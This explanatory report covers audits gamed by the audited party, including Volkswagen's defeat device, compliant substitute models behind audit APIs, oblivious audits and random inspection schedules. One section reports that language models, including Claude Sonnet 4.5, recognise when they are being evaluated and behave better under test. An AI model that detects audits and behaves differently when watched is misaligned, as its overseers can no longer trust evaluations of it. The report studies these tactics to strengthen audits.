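These statistical tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as other customers. If a provider can tell her requests from theirs, it can give her better answers, and then her results will not describe the service they get. In the best-documented example, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

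### How the cars recognised the test

US regulators tested cars in a laboratory, on rollers called a dynamometer, while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule made different cars comparable, but it also made the test easy to recognise, because a car on rollers can cover several miles at the scheduled speeds without anyone turning the steering wheel. On 18 September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen a notice of violation listing signals the software used to recognise a test, including the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running.

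During a test, the car stayed within the limit of 0.07 grams per mile for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, it emitted up to 40 times that amount, or close to 3 grams per mile.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and measuring them on the road. They published their results in spring 2014. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, from another maker, generally stayed within the limit, so road driving alone could not explain the Volkswagen figures.

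### A recall that left the excess in place

Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it began recalling about 500,000 cars and offered a software update as the remedy. According to Lincoln Daily News (2015), Volkswagen told owners in the recall letter that the update would fix a problem with a warning light and that California required it before renewing a car's registration.

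The California Air Resources Board began testing an updated car in May 2015. On the road, its emissions had fallen somewhat but were still far too high. The board's engineers then returned to the laboratory and drove one part of the standard test over and over. Emissions rose during the run, even though the exhaust system was warm enough to clean the gases. Repeating the official test would have been a poor check because Volkswagen had designed the software to recognise it.

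Another Volkswagen update had improved the deception. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's January 2017 press release, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, some cars had developed hardware failures, which engineers attributed to the strain of running in test mode. In 2014 the engineers changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test, and they added the steering-wheel signal to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed this version in cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions. The press release does not identify this update as the December recall.

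Regulators said they would not approve the 2016 diesel models until Volkswagen explained the results, and in early September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The California Air Resources Board later rejected the company's next proposed repair (*Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*). The board also told all carmakers that it would add new procedures to its tests (*Statement by CARB regarding enhanced testing of modern light-duty diesel engines*). By November 2015 further testing had produced evidence of similar software in larger Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models (*Air Resources Board notifies Volkswagen about additional diesel engine violations*). Under its 2017 settlement, Volkswagen had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed it.

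### Why one audit connection is not enough

An online platform can look for signs of an audit in the requests that reach its own servers, without needing a steering-wheel sensor. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent ads, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the ads the regulators would have found. The regulators therefore found fewer fraudulent ads, and Meta avoided the expense of checking its advertisers systematically.

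A few altered answers can be enough. Suppose a lender may accept men and women at rates no more than 10 percentage points apart, and its real gap is 11 points. The auditor submits 200 applications from men and 200 from women. Changing one answer moves that group's acceptance rate by half a point, so the lender passes if it changes two answers out of 400. In general, it must change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × number of applications in the smaller group.

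Some laws require a platform to give auditors a dedicated connection, or audit API. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform that uses this connection to serve a compliant substitute for its real system. If the substitute answers as an honest, compliant system would, the auditor cannot detect the substitution from these answers alone. Asking more questions only gives her a more precise measurement of the substitute, and re-testing doesn't help while the substitute is still in place.

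Their simulation used census data and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model gave women a favourable prediction 24% as often as men, and the standard required at least 80%. Suppose it gave favourable predictions to half the men and 12% of the women. The platform would have to raise the women's rate to 40%, which means reversing 28 of every 88 unfavourable answers, or about 32%. The simulated platform also began to pass when it reversed 32% of these answers.

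### Comparison with a second source

Those reversed answers can also expose the platform. An auditor who submits some of the same cases through the public website will find women whom the audit API accepts and the website rejects. If the two sources should match exactly, one such case shows that something is wrong, though the cause might be a technical error. Researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections.

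The match is usually imperfect. For instance, an audit API may have a field for gender while a recruitment website receives only a CV, so the auditor has to infer gender from the first name. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues used a rule based on the last letter, which was right for 94.2% of the French names in their data. In 127 cross-checks, wrong guesses would produce about seven mismatches even if the platform were honest, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only if she finds a dozen or more.

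They report that 127 cross-checks, out of a budget of 750 queries, detected the 32% manipulation 70% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with their formula. If the platform had altered 32% of the cross-checked answers, there would have been about 43 mismatches and detection would have been almost certain. About 340 cross-checks detected the manipulation every time in the simulation, but each query used for cross-checking leaves one fewer for measuring the bias.

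The comparison works only if the platform does not recognise the auditor on the public website as well, so she may need to vary her internet addresses and imitate ordinary users. She must also find out independently how often honest sources disagree. If the platform supplies this figure, it can claim that a third of answers normally differ and pass off its manipulation as ordinary disagreement.

For a chatbot, an ordinary customer account is the obvious second source of answers. These will differ from the audit API's answers by chance even if the provider is honest, so the auditor has to compare the two distributions, for example with the betting test of Richter and colleagues. Where that test uses answers from an earlier version and from today's version, she would use answers from the audit API and from the customer account.

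The auditor can also compare the platform's answers with correct answers she already knows. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), she collects her own labelled examples, such as posts that any reasonable moderation system should allow. A platform that changes correct answers to look fair will then make more mistakes on these examples than she expects. But if the platform knows which examples she has, it can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass, if such answers exist. The auditor therefore has to keep her examples private, like withheld benchmark questions.

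### What an audit can rule out after the test

A provider may also answer the audit honestly and change its system afterwards. Under the manipulation-proof rule that Ajarra and Basu consider too strict, the provider must keep the same answers to the audited questions, which the auditor could ask again. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues studied how much the system's behaviour on all the other questions could still change.

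Suppose a company has 1,000 possible applicants, 500 women and 500 men, and the auditor checks 50 of each. The company must keep those 100 decisions, but it could accept the other 450 women and reject the other 450 men, or do the reverse. The difference between women's and men's acceptance rates can range from −1 to 1, a width of 2. Between the two extremes it moves by

2 − (share of women checked + share of men checked) = 2 − (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.8.

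The auditor has ruled out only a tenth of the range, and choosing her 100 applicants more cleverly would not have helped. If a type of model can fit any pattern of decisions, she learns nothing about one applicant from the model's decision on another. The theorem shows that no way of choosing questions limits later changes better than a random sample with the same number from each group. A related result extends this to models that fit the audited cases perfectly but make some errors elsewhere.

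The researchers tested four kinds of model on three tabular datasets, with 500 combinations of settings. After an audit of 10% of the cases, the most flexible tree-based models could still change almost as much as the theory allows on two of the datasets. The effect was weaker on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Simple linear models could change much less on the two larger datasets, because each answer constrains many others. The experiments didn't include language models, but these are also highly flexible.

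The figure of 1.8 measures what the audit leaves open and is not a forecast, since no real company would reject every man it was free to reject. A random sample is still a sound way to estimate the gap on the day of the test. But the result makes it hard to defend a certificate that is based only on answers and is meant to stay valid after updates. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more access than sending questions gives them.

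### An audit in which the provider cannot see the questions that count

The oblivious audit, published in August 2026, deals with the provider that alters its answers during the test. The auditor and provider first agree on a large pool of questions. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a digest that commits it to those answers without revealing them. The auditor then draws a random sample from the pool and retrieves only the answers she needs, without the provider learning which ones.

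This last step uses a cryptographic method called private information retrieval. Suppose the pool has four questions with the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the auditor wants the second. She sends the list 0, 1, 0, 0. The provider multiplies each answer by the matching number on her list and adds the results:

(1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0,

which is the second answer. The auditor encrypts her list in a way that lets the provider do this arithmetic without reading the numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only she can decrypt it. If the provider uses different answers from the ones it committed to, a further check exposes the switch.

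In a hypothetical audit of 500 loan applications, half from women, a lender's approval rates for men and women differ by 30 percentage points, and the limit is 10. If the lender knows which applications are being audited, it can hide the excess by altering 50 answers. If the 500 are hidden in a pool of 10,000, it has to reduce the gap across the whole pool, which takes about 1,000 altered answers.

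The auditor catches the lender with check questions, whose true answers she already knows from another source. If she includes ten that the lender cannot recognise, the chance that it has altered at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. This chance is the same in both audits because the lender alters 10% of the answers in each, so altering more answers does not automatically make it easier to catch.

The advantage comes from the lender's uncertainty about the sample. If the lender lowers the gap in the pool to exactly 10 points, a random sample will exceed the limit about half the time. By the usual sampling formula, the lender needs a margin of roughly 4 points to pass four times out of five, so it has to alter about 1,200 answers instead of 1,000. This raises the altered share to 12% and the chance of detection to 72%. Godinot and colleagues use a more cautious formula, which gives a margin of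 about 15 points. That margin is sure to be enough, but a smaller one may do, so their formula can overstate how many answers the lender has to alter.

Their simulations cover seven combinations of data and protected attribute. The provider tries to hide half its gap, and the pool is twice the size of the audit. The table shows three of the combinations, with 50 check questions.

| Data and protected attribute | Altered answers: known questions | Altered answers: hidden questions | Detection: known | Detection: hidden |
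|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The share of altered answers doubles in each case, largely because of how the researchers set up the comparison. In all seven combinations, the margin from their formula exceeded the permitted gap, so they assumed that the provider would remove the gap completely. They therefore compared a provider that hides half its gap with one that hides all of it. A provider willing to accept a somewhat higher risk of failing could alter fewer answers and would be harder to detect. The hate-speech figures are low in both audits because the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8% of the pool, so a few changes were enough.

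### What the protocol costs and assumes

The cryptography takes little computing time. Not counting preparation, retrieving an answer took about a millisecond from a 128 KiB database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB one. The provider also has to run its system on the whole pool, so in the lending example it answers twenty times as many questions as in an ordinary audit. In return, the auditor learns no more about the provider's system than before, which may make a company with trade secrets more willing to take part.

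The protocol assumes that a regulator can require the provider to take part and that the pool resembles the cases the system handles in practice. The calculations also require knowing how much one altered answer can change the measured result, which is simple for acceptance rates but harder for a chatbot's free text. Most importantly, the auditor needs check questions that the provider cannot identify, with true answers from another source. Without them, she has only one source of answers, and the provider could use a compliant substitute to answer the entire pool.

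The number of altered answers is a suitable measure of a provider's effort if it has to change them one by one. But a chatbot provider could use a stricter filter to change a thousand answers as easily as fifty. It would only have to switch the filter on while processing the pool, and hiding which questions count would do little to prevent this. A stronger design would let the auditor send encrypted questions straight to the model, with no agreed pool. Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow for general use, because the computer would have to do every step of the model's calculation on encrypted numbers.

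### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from the test conditions, so nobody at the company had to know when a regulator was testing a particular car. A language model may likewise recognise an audit from the auditor's questions, which can look artificial if they contain invented company names or a conveniently placed temptation, or follow the format of a well-known benchmark. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to detect tests, a model may learn to do so from training text that discusses AI evaluations, without its developer intending it.

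Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on the accuracy scale that Chauvin and colleagues also used, which means that given one test and one real conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on simple chats.

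The models in that study were asked directly whether they were looking at a test, so the study doesn't show that they would raise the possibility themselves or act on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, comes closer. In about 13% of the transcripts produced by an automated auditor, the model remarked that it might be in a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests, so its good results seem to have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. The model could also have recognised tests without saying so, and the 13% figure would not include those. Newer models have since replaced the ones measured in both cases, so the results are a weak guide to how well current models recognise tests.

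An unannounced inspection date keeps the developer from preparing, but the model can still recognise the questions. The oblivious audit has the same weakness because the model receives every question in the pool, and if all 10,000 look like tests, it may behave unusually well throughout. The comparison with a customer account can also fail if the auditor sends the same artificial questions by both routes. The model may recognise them both times, and the matching answers would then wrongly suggest that the audit reflects normal use.

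Examining how the model behaves in real conversations is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road. An auditor could score a random sample of conversations for the property being audited, or remove personal details from real requests and use them as test questions. Either way she needs the provider's records and a lawful way to read them, and harmful requests may be so rare that she has to search a very large number of conversations to find enough. She can also make her invented questions more realistic, but she should then measure whether the model still recognises them as tests, because a low failure rate on questions it recognises is weak evidence of how it behaves with users.

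## Unannounced inspections in medicine and random audit schedules for AI

Volkswagen's software had to detect when a test was under way, but Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, knew when to expect its auditor because every visit was announced in advance.

To sell implants in the European Union, PIP needed approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check medical devices. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. A patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, later sued TÜV Rheinland, and the Court of Justice of the European Union described the inspections in its February 2017 judgment. The auditors visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested.

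For most of that period, PIP filled most of its implants with its own cheap silicone gel instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had ordered staff to hide this from TÜV Rheinland. The fraud was discovered because surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. The French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and concluded that most implants made since 2001 contained the unapproved gel. By then, about 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants. In 2013, a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

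The case doesn't prove that surprise alone would have been enough. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong gel, and an auditor could have asked for those on an announced visit too. The French inspectors also knew about the ruptures, so they had reason to look closely at the filling.

### What the EU required afterwards

In September 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without notice at least once every three years, and more often if a device was high-risk or they had grounds for suspicion. At least two auditors should spend at least a day on site, take a sample from recent production and check it against the approved design. They should also trace the critical materials, which for PIP would have meant the gel. Manufacturers were to tell the notified body when their factories would be idle so that auditors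 could avoid those periods.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory but lowered their minimum frequency to once every five years. The notified body must choose the dates at random, keep its plan secret from the manufacturer and test samples. Announced surveillance continues at least once a year.

At the minimum rate, a company that committed fraud for one year would have roughly a one in five chance of an unannounced audit during that time. A company that did so for nine years, like PIP, would have at least one.

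### The Danish hospital trial

PIP is a single case, so studies that compare inspections with and without notice provide more useful evidence. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that AI policy has neglected what other fields have learned about audits, and its survey includes nursing-home inspections.

The best experiment took place in Danish public hospitals. For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 hospitals, and 23 took part. They randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced inspection and 11 to an announced one. Every hospital received a date for a closing meeting and assumed that the inspectors would come two days before it, but in the unannounced group they came about three months earlier. Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked up to 113 points in each department, such as whether staff identified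 patients correctly.

The researchers expected to find shortcomings in 10% of checks without notice, double the 5% expected with notice. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0% of checks without notice and 96.5% with notice. After adjustment for the items checked, the rate was 0.6 percentage points lower without notice (*p* = 0.54; 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher). Six standards critical to patient safety showed no significant difference either.

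The trial was less precise than 16,202 measurements would usually make it, because results from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed. The range accounts for this and still excludes the expected five-point difference, although it is based on only 23 hospitals.

A more serious limitation is that the hospitals had little reason to prepare even when they knew the date, because the organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have done nothing to prepare. The trial is good evidence that surprise adds little when nothing depends on the result, but PIP would have lost its right to sell implants if it had failed an inspection.

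*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) studied Dutch nursing homes that were inspected first without notice and later with it. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of the care residents received. Klerks and colleagues preferred announced visits for judging how a home was organised. The order of the visits should have favoured the unannounced ones, since homes could correct faults before the second inspection.

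Australia, by contrast, made short-notice assessments, for example with 48 hours' warning, mandatory for all hospitals after a further trial in 2017, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*. An earlier pilot study cited by Ehlers and colleagues had indicated that more organisations would fail if inspectors gave only short notice.

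### Unannounced visits at predictable times

Inspections matter much more to American nursing homes because the results are public, affect which homes patients choose, and can cost a home its government funding. The law requires inspectors to arrive without notice, but Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes still temporarily improved their staffing levels for inspections. On the peak day, an average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nursing assistants' work. It admitted 9% fewer patients and temporarily discharged 4% more, often to a hospital, so that each employee had fewer people to look after. Staffing returned to normal or slightly below it the day after the inspectors left.

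Some of this may have begun before the inspectors arrived, but the records of when inspections started are too unreliable to tell. A home could also have reacted during the inspection, which lasts about five days. Similarly, an AI developer that noticed an auditor's requests could tighten its filters partway through a long audit. Sending all the requests within a few minutes would give the developer less time to react, although a sudden burst may attract attention.

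The inflated ratings were still informative. Chen and Dillender estimate that going to a home with an above-median inspection rating lowered a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. A family can therefore use inflated ratings to choose between two homes, if most homes inflate them to a similar degree. But a regulator can't use them to decide whether a home meets a fixed minimum. Likewise, an AI auditor can't use inflated results to decide whether a chatbot meets a standard that allows it to answer at most 5% of harmful requests.

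Even when nobody leaks the date, a nursing home can guess roughly when the next inspection is due. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, show that 74% of inspections took place between 40 and 60 weeks after the previous one. For about 35 weeks after an inspection, the chance of another was close to zero. Homes used fewer staff and took less care during those weeks, then improved as the next visit approached. Patients were also more likely to die during those weeks, and Gandhi and colleagues found no sign that this was because the homes were treating sicker people then.

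They used these patterns to simulate other schedules. In their model, the existing inspections save 886 lives a year compared with having none. Making the dates fully unpredictable, with the same number of inspections, would save about 89 more lives a year, or 10%. Regulators would need 10% more inspections to save as many lives under the present timetable. Inspecting on exact annual dates would save 12.9% fewer lives than the present system. These figures depend on the model, since no regulator has tried the alternatives.

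More frequent inspections can help people evade the rules if the schedule is regular. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports on a field experiment on a Chilean ban on selling hake, in which vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable visits as under any other arrangement. Frequent visits had given them more chances to learn the inspectors' timetable. Extra visits can also have little effect for other reasons. In the Indian state of Gujarat, additional pollution inspections barely reduced average emissions.

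### When a random date works better than a fixed one

Suppose a chatbot's filter is too weak in three months of the year, and an auditor tests the chatbot in four. Assume that her test always detects the weak filter if it is in place that month. If she draws the four months at random, the probability that she misses all three bad months is

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9) ≈ 0.25,

so she catches the fault about 75% of the time. If the developer knows the dates and can restore the strong filter for each test, she never catches it.

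If the fault is an accident, however, fixed dates can be better. Suppose the auditor tests in March, June, September and December. Any three consecutive months include one of these, so she is certain to catch a fault that lasts that long, provided the developer doesn't know about it or can't suspend it. Tests in four random months would still catch it only 75% of the time, because random dates sometimes leave long gaps.

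She could compromise by testing in one randomly chosen month each quarter. This would catch a three-month accident at least 78% of the time and leave the developer unsure of the date. But if she tested in January, the developer would know that no other test was coming until April, much as a nursing home can expect no new inspection for months after the last one.

The economist Edward Lazear showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) that secrecy can also be the worse choice for deterrence. His main example is a police force with too few officers to watch every road. If drivers don't know where the officers are, they will slow down everywhere when the fine is high but risk speeding everywhere when it is low. With a low fine, the police would do better to announce their positions so that drivers at least slow down there.

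The same reasoning applies to test dates. Suppose the developer gains *B* from each month with a weak filter and pays a penalty *F* if a test catches it. If each month has a probability *q* of being a test month, the weak filter is worthwhile whenever

*B* > *qF*.

With four random tests a year, *q* is one third. Let *B* be 1. A penalty of 4 gives an expected loss of 1.33 a month, which is more than *B*, so the developer keeps the strong filter all year. With announced dates, it would keep the filter strong for only four months. A penalty of 2 gives an expected loss of 0.67, which is less than *B*, so the developer weakens the filter all year and accepts the penalties, whereas announced tests would have protected users for four months. The auditor would still learn the filter's true state from the random tests, which matters if she can withdraw a certificate. In the Danish trial the formal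 penalty was zero, so on this reasoning neither kind of visit would have changed what the hospitals did.

The nursing homes responded more gradually. A small risk of inspection raised their effort a lot and further increases added less, so a steady moderate risk produced more effort overall than months of no risk followed by months of high risk. For instance, if effort equaled the square root of the monthly risk in percent, six months at zero and six at 16% would give an average effort of 2, while twelve months at 8% would give 2.8.

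Inspections also keep the public informed, and regular dates do this better because no result becomes very old. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model the trade-off between providing information and preventing slacking. Regular reviews are best in their model when the regulator mainly wants up-to-date information, and inspections at a constant random rate are best when it mainly wants to prevent slacking. If both matter, the best schedule may have a period without inspections after each one, then random dates. The trade-off seems small for nursing homes, where Gandhi and colleagues estimate that unpredictable dates would leave regulators with only 2.7% less information in an average week.

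*Should the Timing of Inspections Be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) adds that random inspections suit work that mainly prevents breakdowns, while predictable ones suit work that mainly brings success sooner. Maintaining a chatbot's filters is closer to preventing breakdowns.

### Five audit policies against five ways of gaming

AI companies may soon face many rounds of checks, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated how a company might exploit such a regime. In their simulation, a company reports a fairness score in each of 12 rounds, representing six years of half-yearly reports. The true score drifts a little from round to round. In the rounds she audits, the auditor learns the true score and flags the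 report if the two scores differ by more than 1.96 standard errors. The standard error is calculated from the reported score and the number of people the report covers. For a reported score of 50%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 people and 9.8 points with 100.

The company follows one of five strategies:

| Strategy | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Delay | The true score from two rounds earlier |
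| Drift | The true score plus 5 points, every time |
| Cherry-pick | The best of five noisy estimates, on average about 4.5 points too high |
| Attrition | When the true score is below 40%, a score 5 points too high that covers 100 people instead of 1,000 |
| Audit-aware drift | The truth in audited rounds, and 5 points too much in all others |

The next table shows the average number of rounds before each of the five audit policies detected the company. A run in which the company escaped detection counts as 12 rounds. The attrition runs started from a true score of 30%, and the others started from 50%.

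| Audit policy | Delay | Drift | Cherry-pick | Attrition | Audit-aware drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot: the sixth round only | 10.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 | never | never |
| Periodic: every third round | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | never | never |
| Random: four rounds drawn by lot | 7.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 | never | never |
| Minimum sample: periodic, and flags any report on fewer than 500 people | 6.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | never |
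| Escalation: the fifth and ninth rounds, then every round after a gap above 4 points | 8.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | never | never |

The random policy's small lead over the periodic one against drift is weak evidence that surprise helps. Drift is always large enough to flag, so the auditor detects it in the first round she audits. The periodic policy's first audit is in the third round, while the first of the random policy's four audits happened to come a little earlier on average. A periodic policy that began in the first round would have done better than the random one.

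Attrition works because a smaller sample widens the auditor's margin enough to cover the 5-point exaggeration. Under the escalation policy, the gap triggered audits in eight of the 12 rounds, but none flagged the company because each report was within the margin. The minimum-sample rule detected attrition at once, but it would also flag an honest company with only 400 users to report on, so a regulator would need a way to tell the two apart.

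Four audits wrongly flagged an honest company at least once in 16.5% to 19.5% of runs when its reports contained ordinary sampling error. A stricter threshold reduced that rate to 6.5% or less, but the periodic policy then took 4.2 rounds to detect cherry-picking instead of 2.7.

### Random dates that the company knew

Every policy, including the random one, failed against audit-aware drift because the company knew the audit dates from the start in all of these runs. Burnat and Davidson therefore avoid calling the random policy a surprise audit. The set-up guaranteed that it would fail, because an auditor can find nothing if the company tells the truth in every audited round.

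In a further experiment, the company did not know the audit dates, only that the auditor would draw four of the twelve rounds. A company that exaggerated in every round was caught after 1.3 rounds on average. A company that guessed four dates, told the truth on those and exaggerated in the other eight rounds was caught after an average of 2.1. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. The second company could have escaped only by guessing all four dates correctly, a chance of one in 495.

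A more cautious company would escape detection more often, a quarter of the time if it exaggerated in only three of the 12 rounds, as in the example of the weak filter, and two times in three if it exaggerated only once. Burnat and Davidson did not test such strategies, and their simulated companies have no profits or fines to weigh against each other. The companies also carry on as before when they are caught, so the benchmark measures whether an auditor would notice gaming, not whether the prospect of an audit would prevent it. Burnat and Davidson chose the sizes of the exaggeration and the samples to make the strategies work, and don't claim to know how common such gaming is among real companies.

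An auditor can therefore publish her rule, for example four months a year drawn by lot, as long as she keeps the dates secret. In case the company suspects her of choosing months that suit her, she could have someone else witness the draw and give the company a cryptographic digest of the dates beforehand, much as the provider commits to its answers in an oblivious audit. Surprise visits to an AI company's offices would need the company's agreement. She can test a public chatbot without that agreement, but the date stays secret only until the company recognises her account. Checks as cheap as log-probability tracking can run every hour, so she doesn't need to choose dates for them.

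## Random assignment and rotation of auditors in Gujarat and in company accounts

An auditor who arrives without notice can still write a lenient report. In most audit markets, the audited company picks the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it. Poly Implant Prothèse, for example, hired and paid TÜV Rheinland. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when someone else makes those decisions. It compared factories that hired their own pollution auditors with factories that were assigned one at random.

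### How plants bought their audits

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's environmental regulator, oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the Gujarat High Court, dissatisfied with the results of official inspections, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit. Each plant in the study had to hire a private firm to do this. The firm visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the board.

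The scheme's rules included several safeguards. The board recertified each audit team every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

The price of an audit may explain why. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. An auditor who made up readings could charge less than one who took them, and a firm known for leniency could expect more customers.

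### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and kept the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one by lot |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
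| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat a random fifth of the readings, without notice |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the last |

The repeat measurements, which the researchers call backchecks, usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit. Auditors knew backchecks would happen but not which readings the colleges would repeat. If each visit had an independent one-in-five chance of a backcheck, an auditor who invented the readings on ten visits would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of being backchecked at least once. In the first year, a bad result carried no stated penalty, although auditors may have feared losing future work.

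Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare these measurements with the auditors' reports.

### Reports just below the limit

At the old-rule plants, auditors reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant, were within the limit, but 59% of the backcheck readings were above it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the backchecks. If plants had been aiming for that range to save money on pollution control, the backchecks should have clustered there too.

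Across all pollutants, audits under the old rules showed about 85% of readings within the limits, while backchecks showed 56%, a gap of 29 percentage points. The new rules reduced this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the new auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

Temporary clean-ups could explain some of the 29-point gap, but not most of it unless plants were much less inclined to stage them when the auditor was independent. Plants knew when their auditor was coming and could have run their pollution controls harder that day, which would make an accurate reading look false ten days later. But plants under the new rules also knew the audit dates, and their gap was only about 5 points.

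The new rules might also have attracted more honest firms, so the researchers looked at firms that worked under both sets of rules (nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010). These firms reported readings within the limit 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules. A comparison that also accounts for the backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but this result is less certain (*p* = 0.12). If that result is right, an auditor's honesty depended largely on the terms it worked under, and a regulator that only screens auditors for good character would miss much of the problem.

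### What the plants did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, reports a combined 28% reduction for air and water, which does not show this difference.

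The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. The board's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. When its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the electricity, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. A very dirty plant was therefore much more likely to face a severe penalty after a truthful report than a plant slightly over the limit.

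A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules strongly affect the average. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations, so the readings were probably real. They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but this estimate rests on rough assumptions about the harm pollution does.

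An AI audit would need similar consequences to change what a developer does. If a developer gets the same mild letter whether its chatbot answers 8% of harmful requests or 5.1%, a more honest auditor will make the public record more accurate but give the developer little reason to restore its filters.

### Why the experiment cannot separate the four changes

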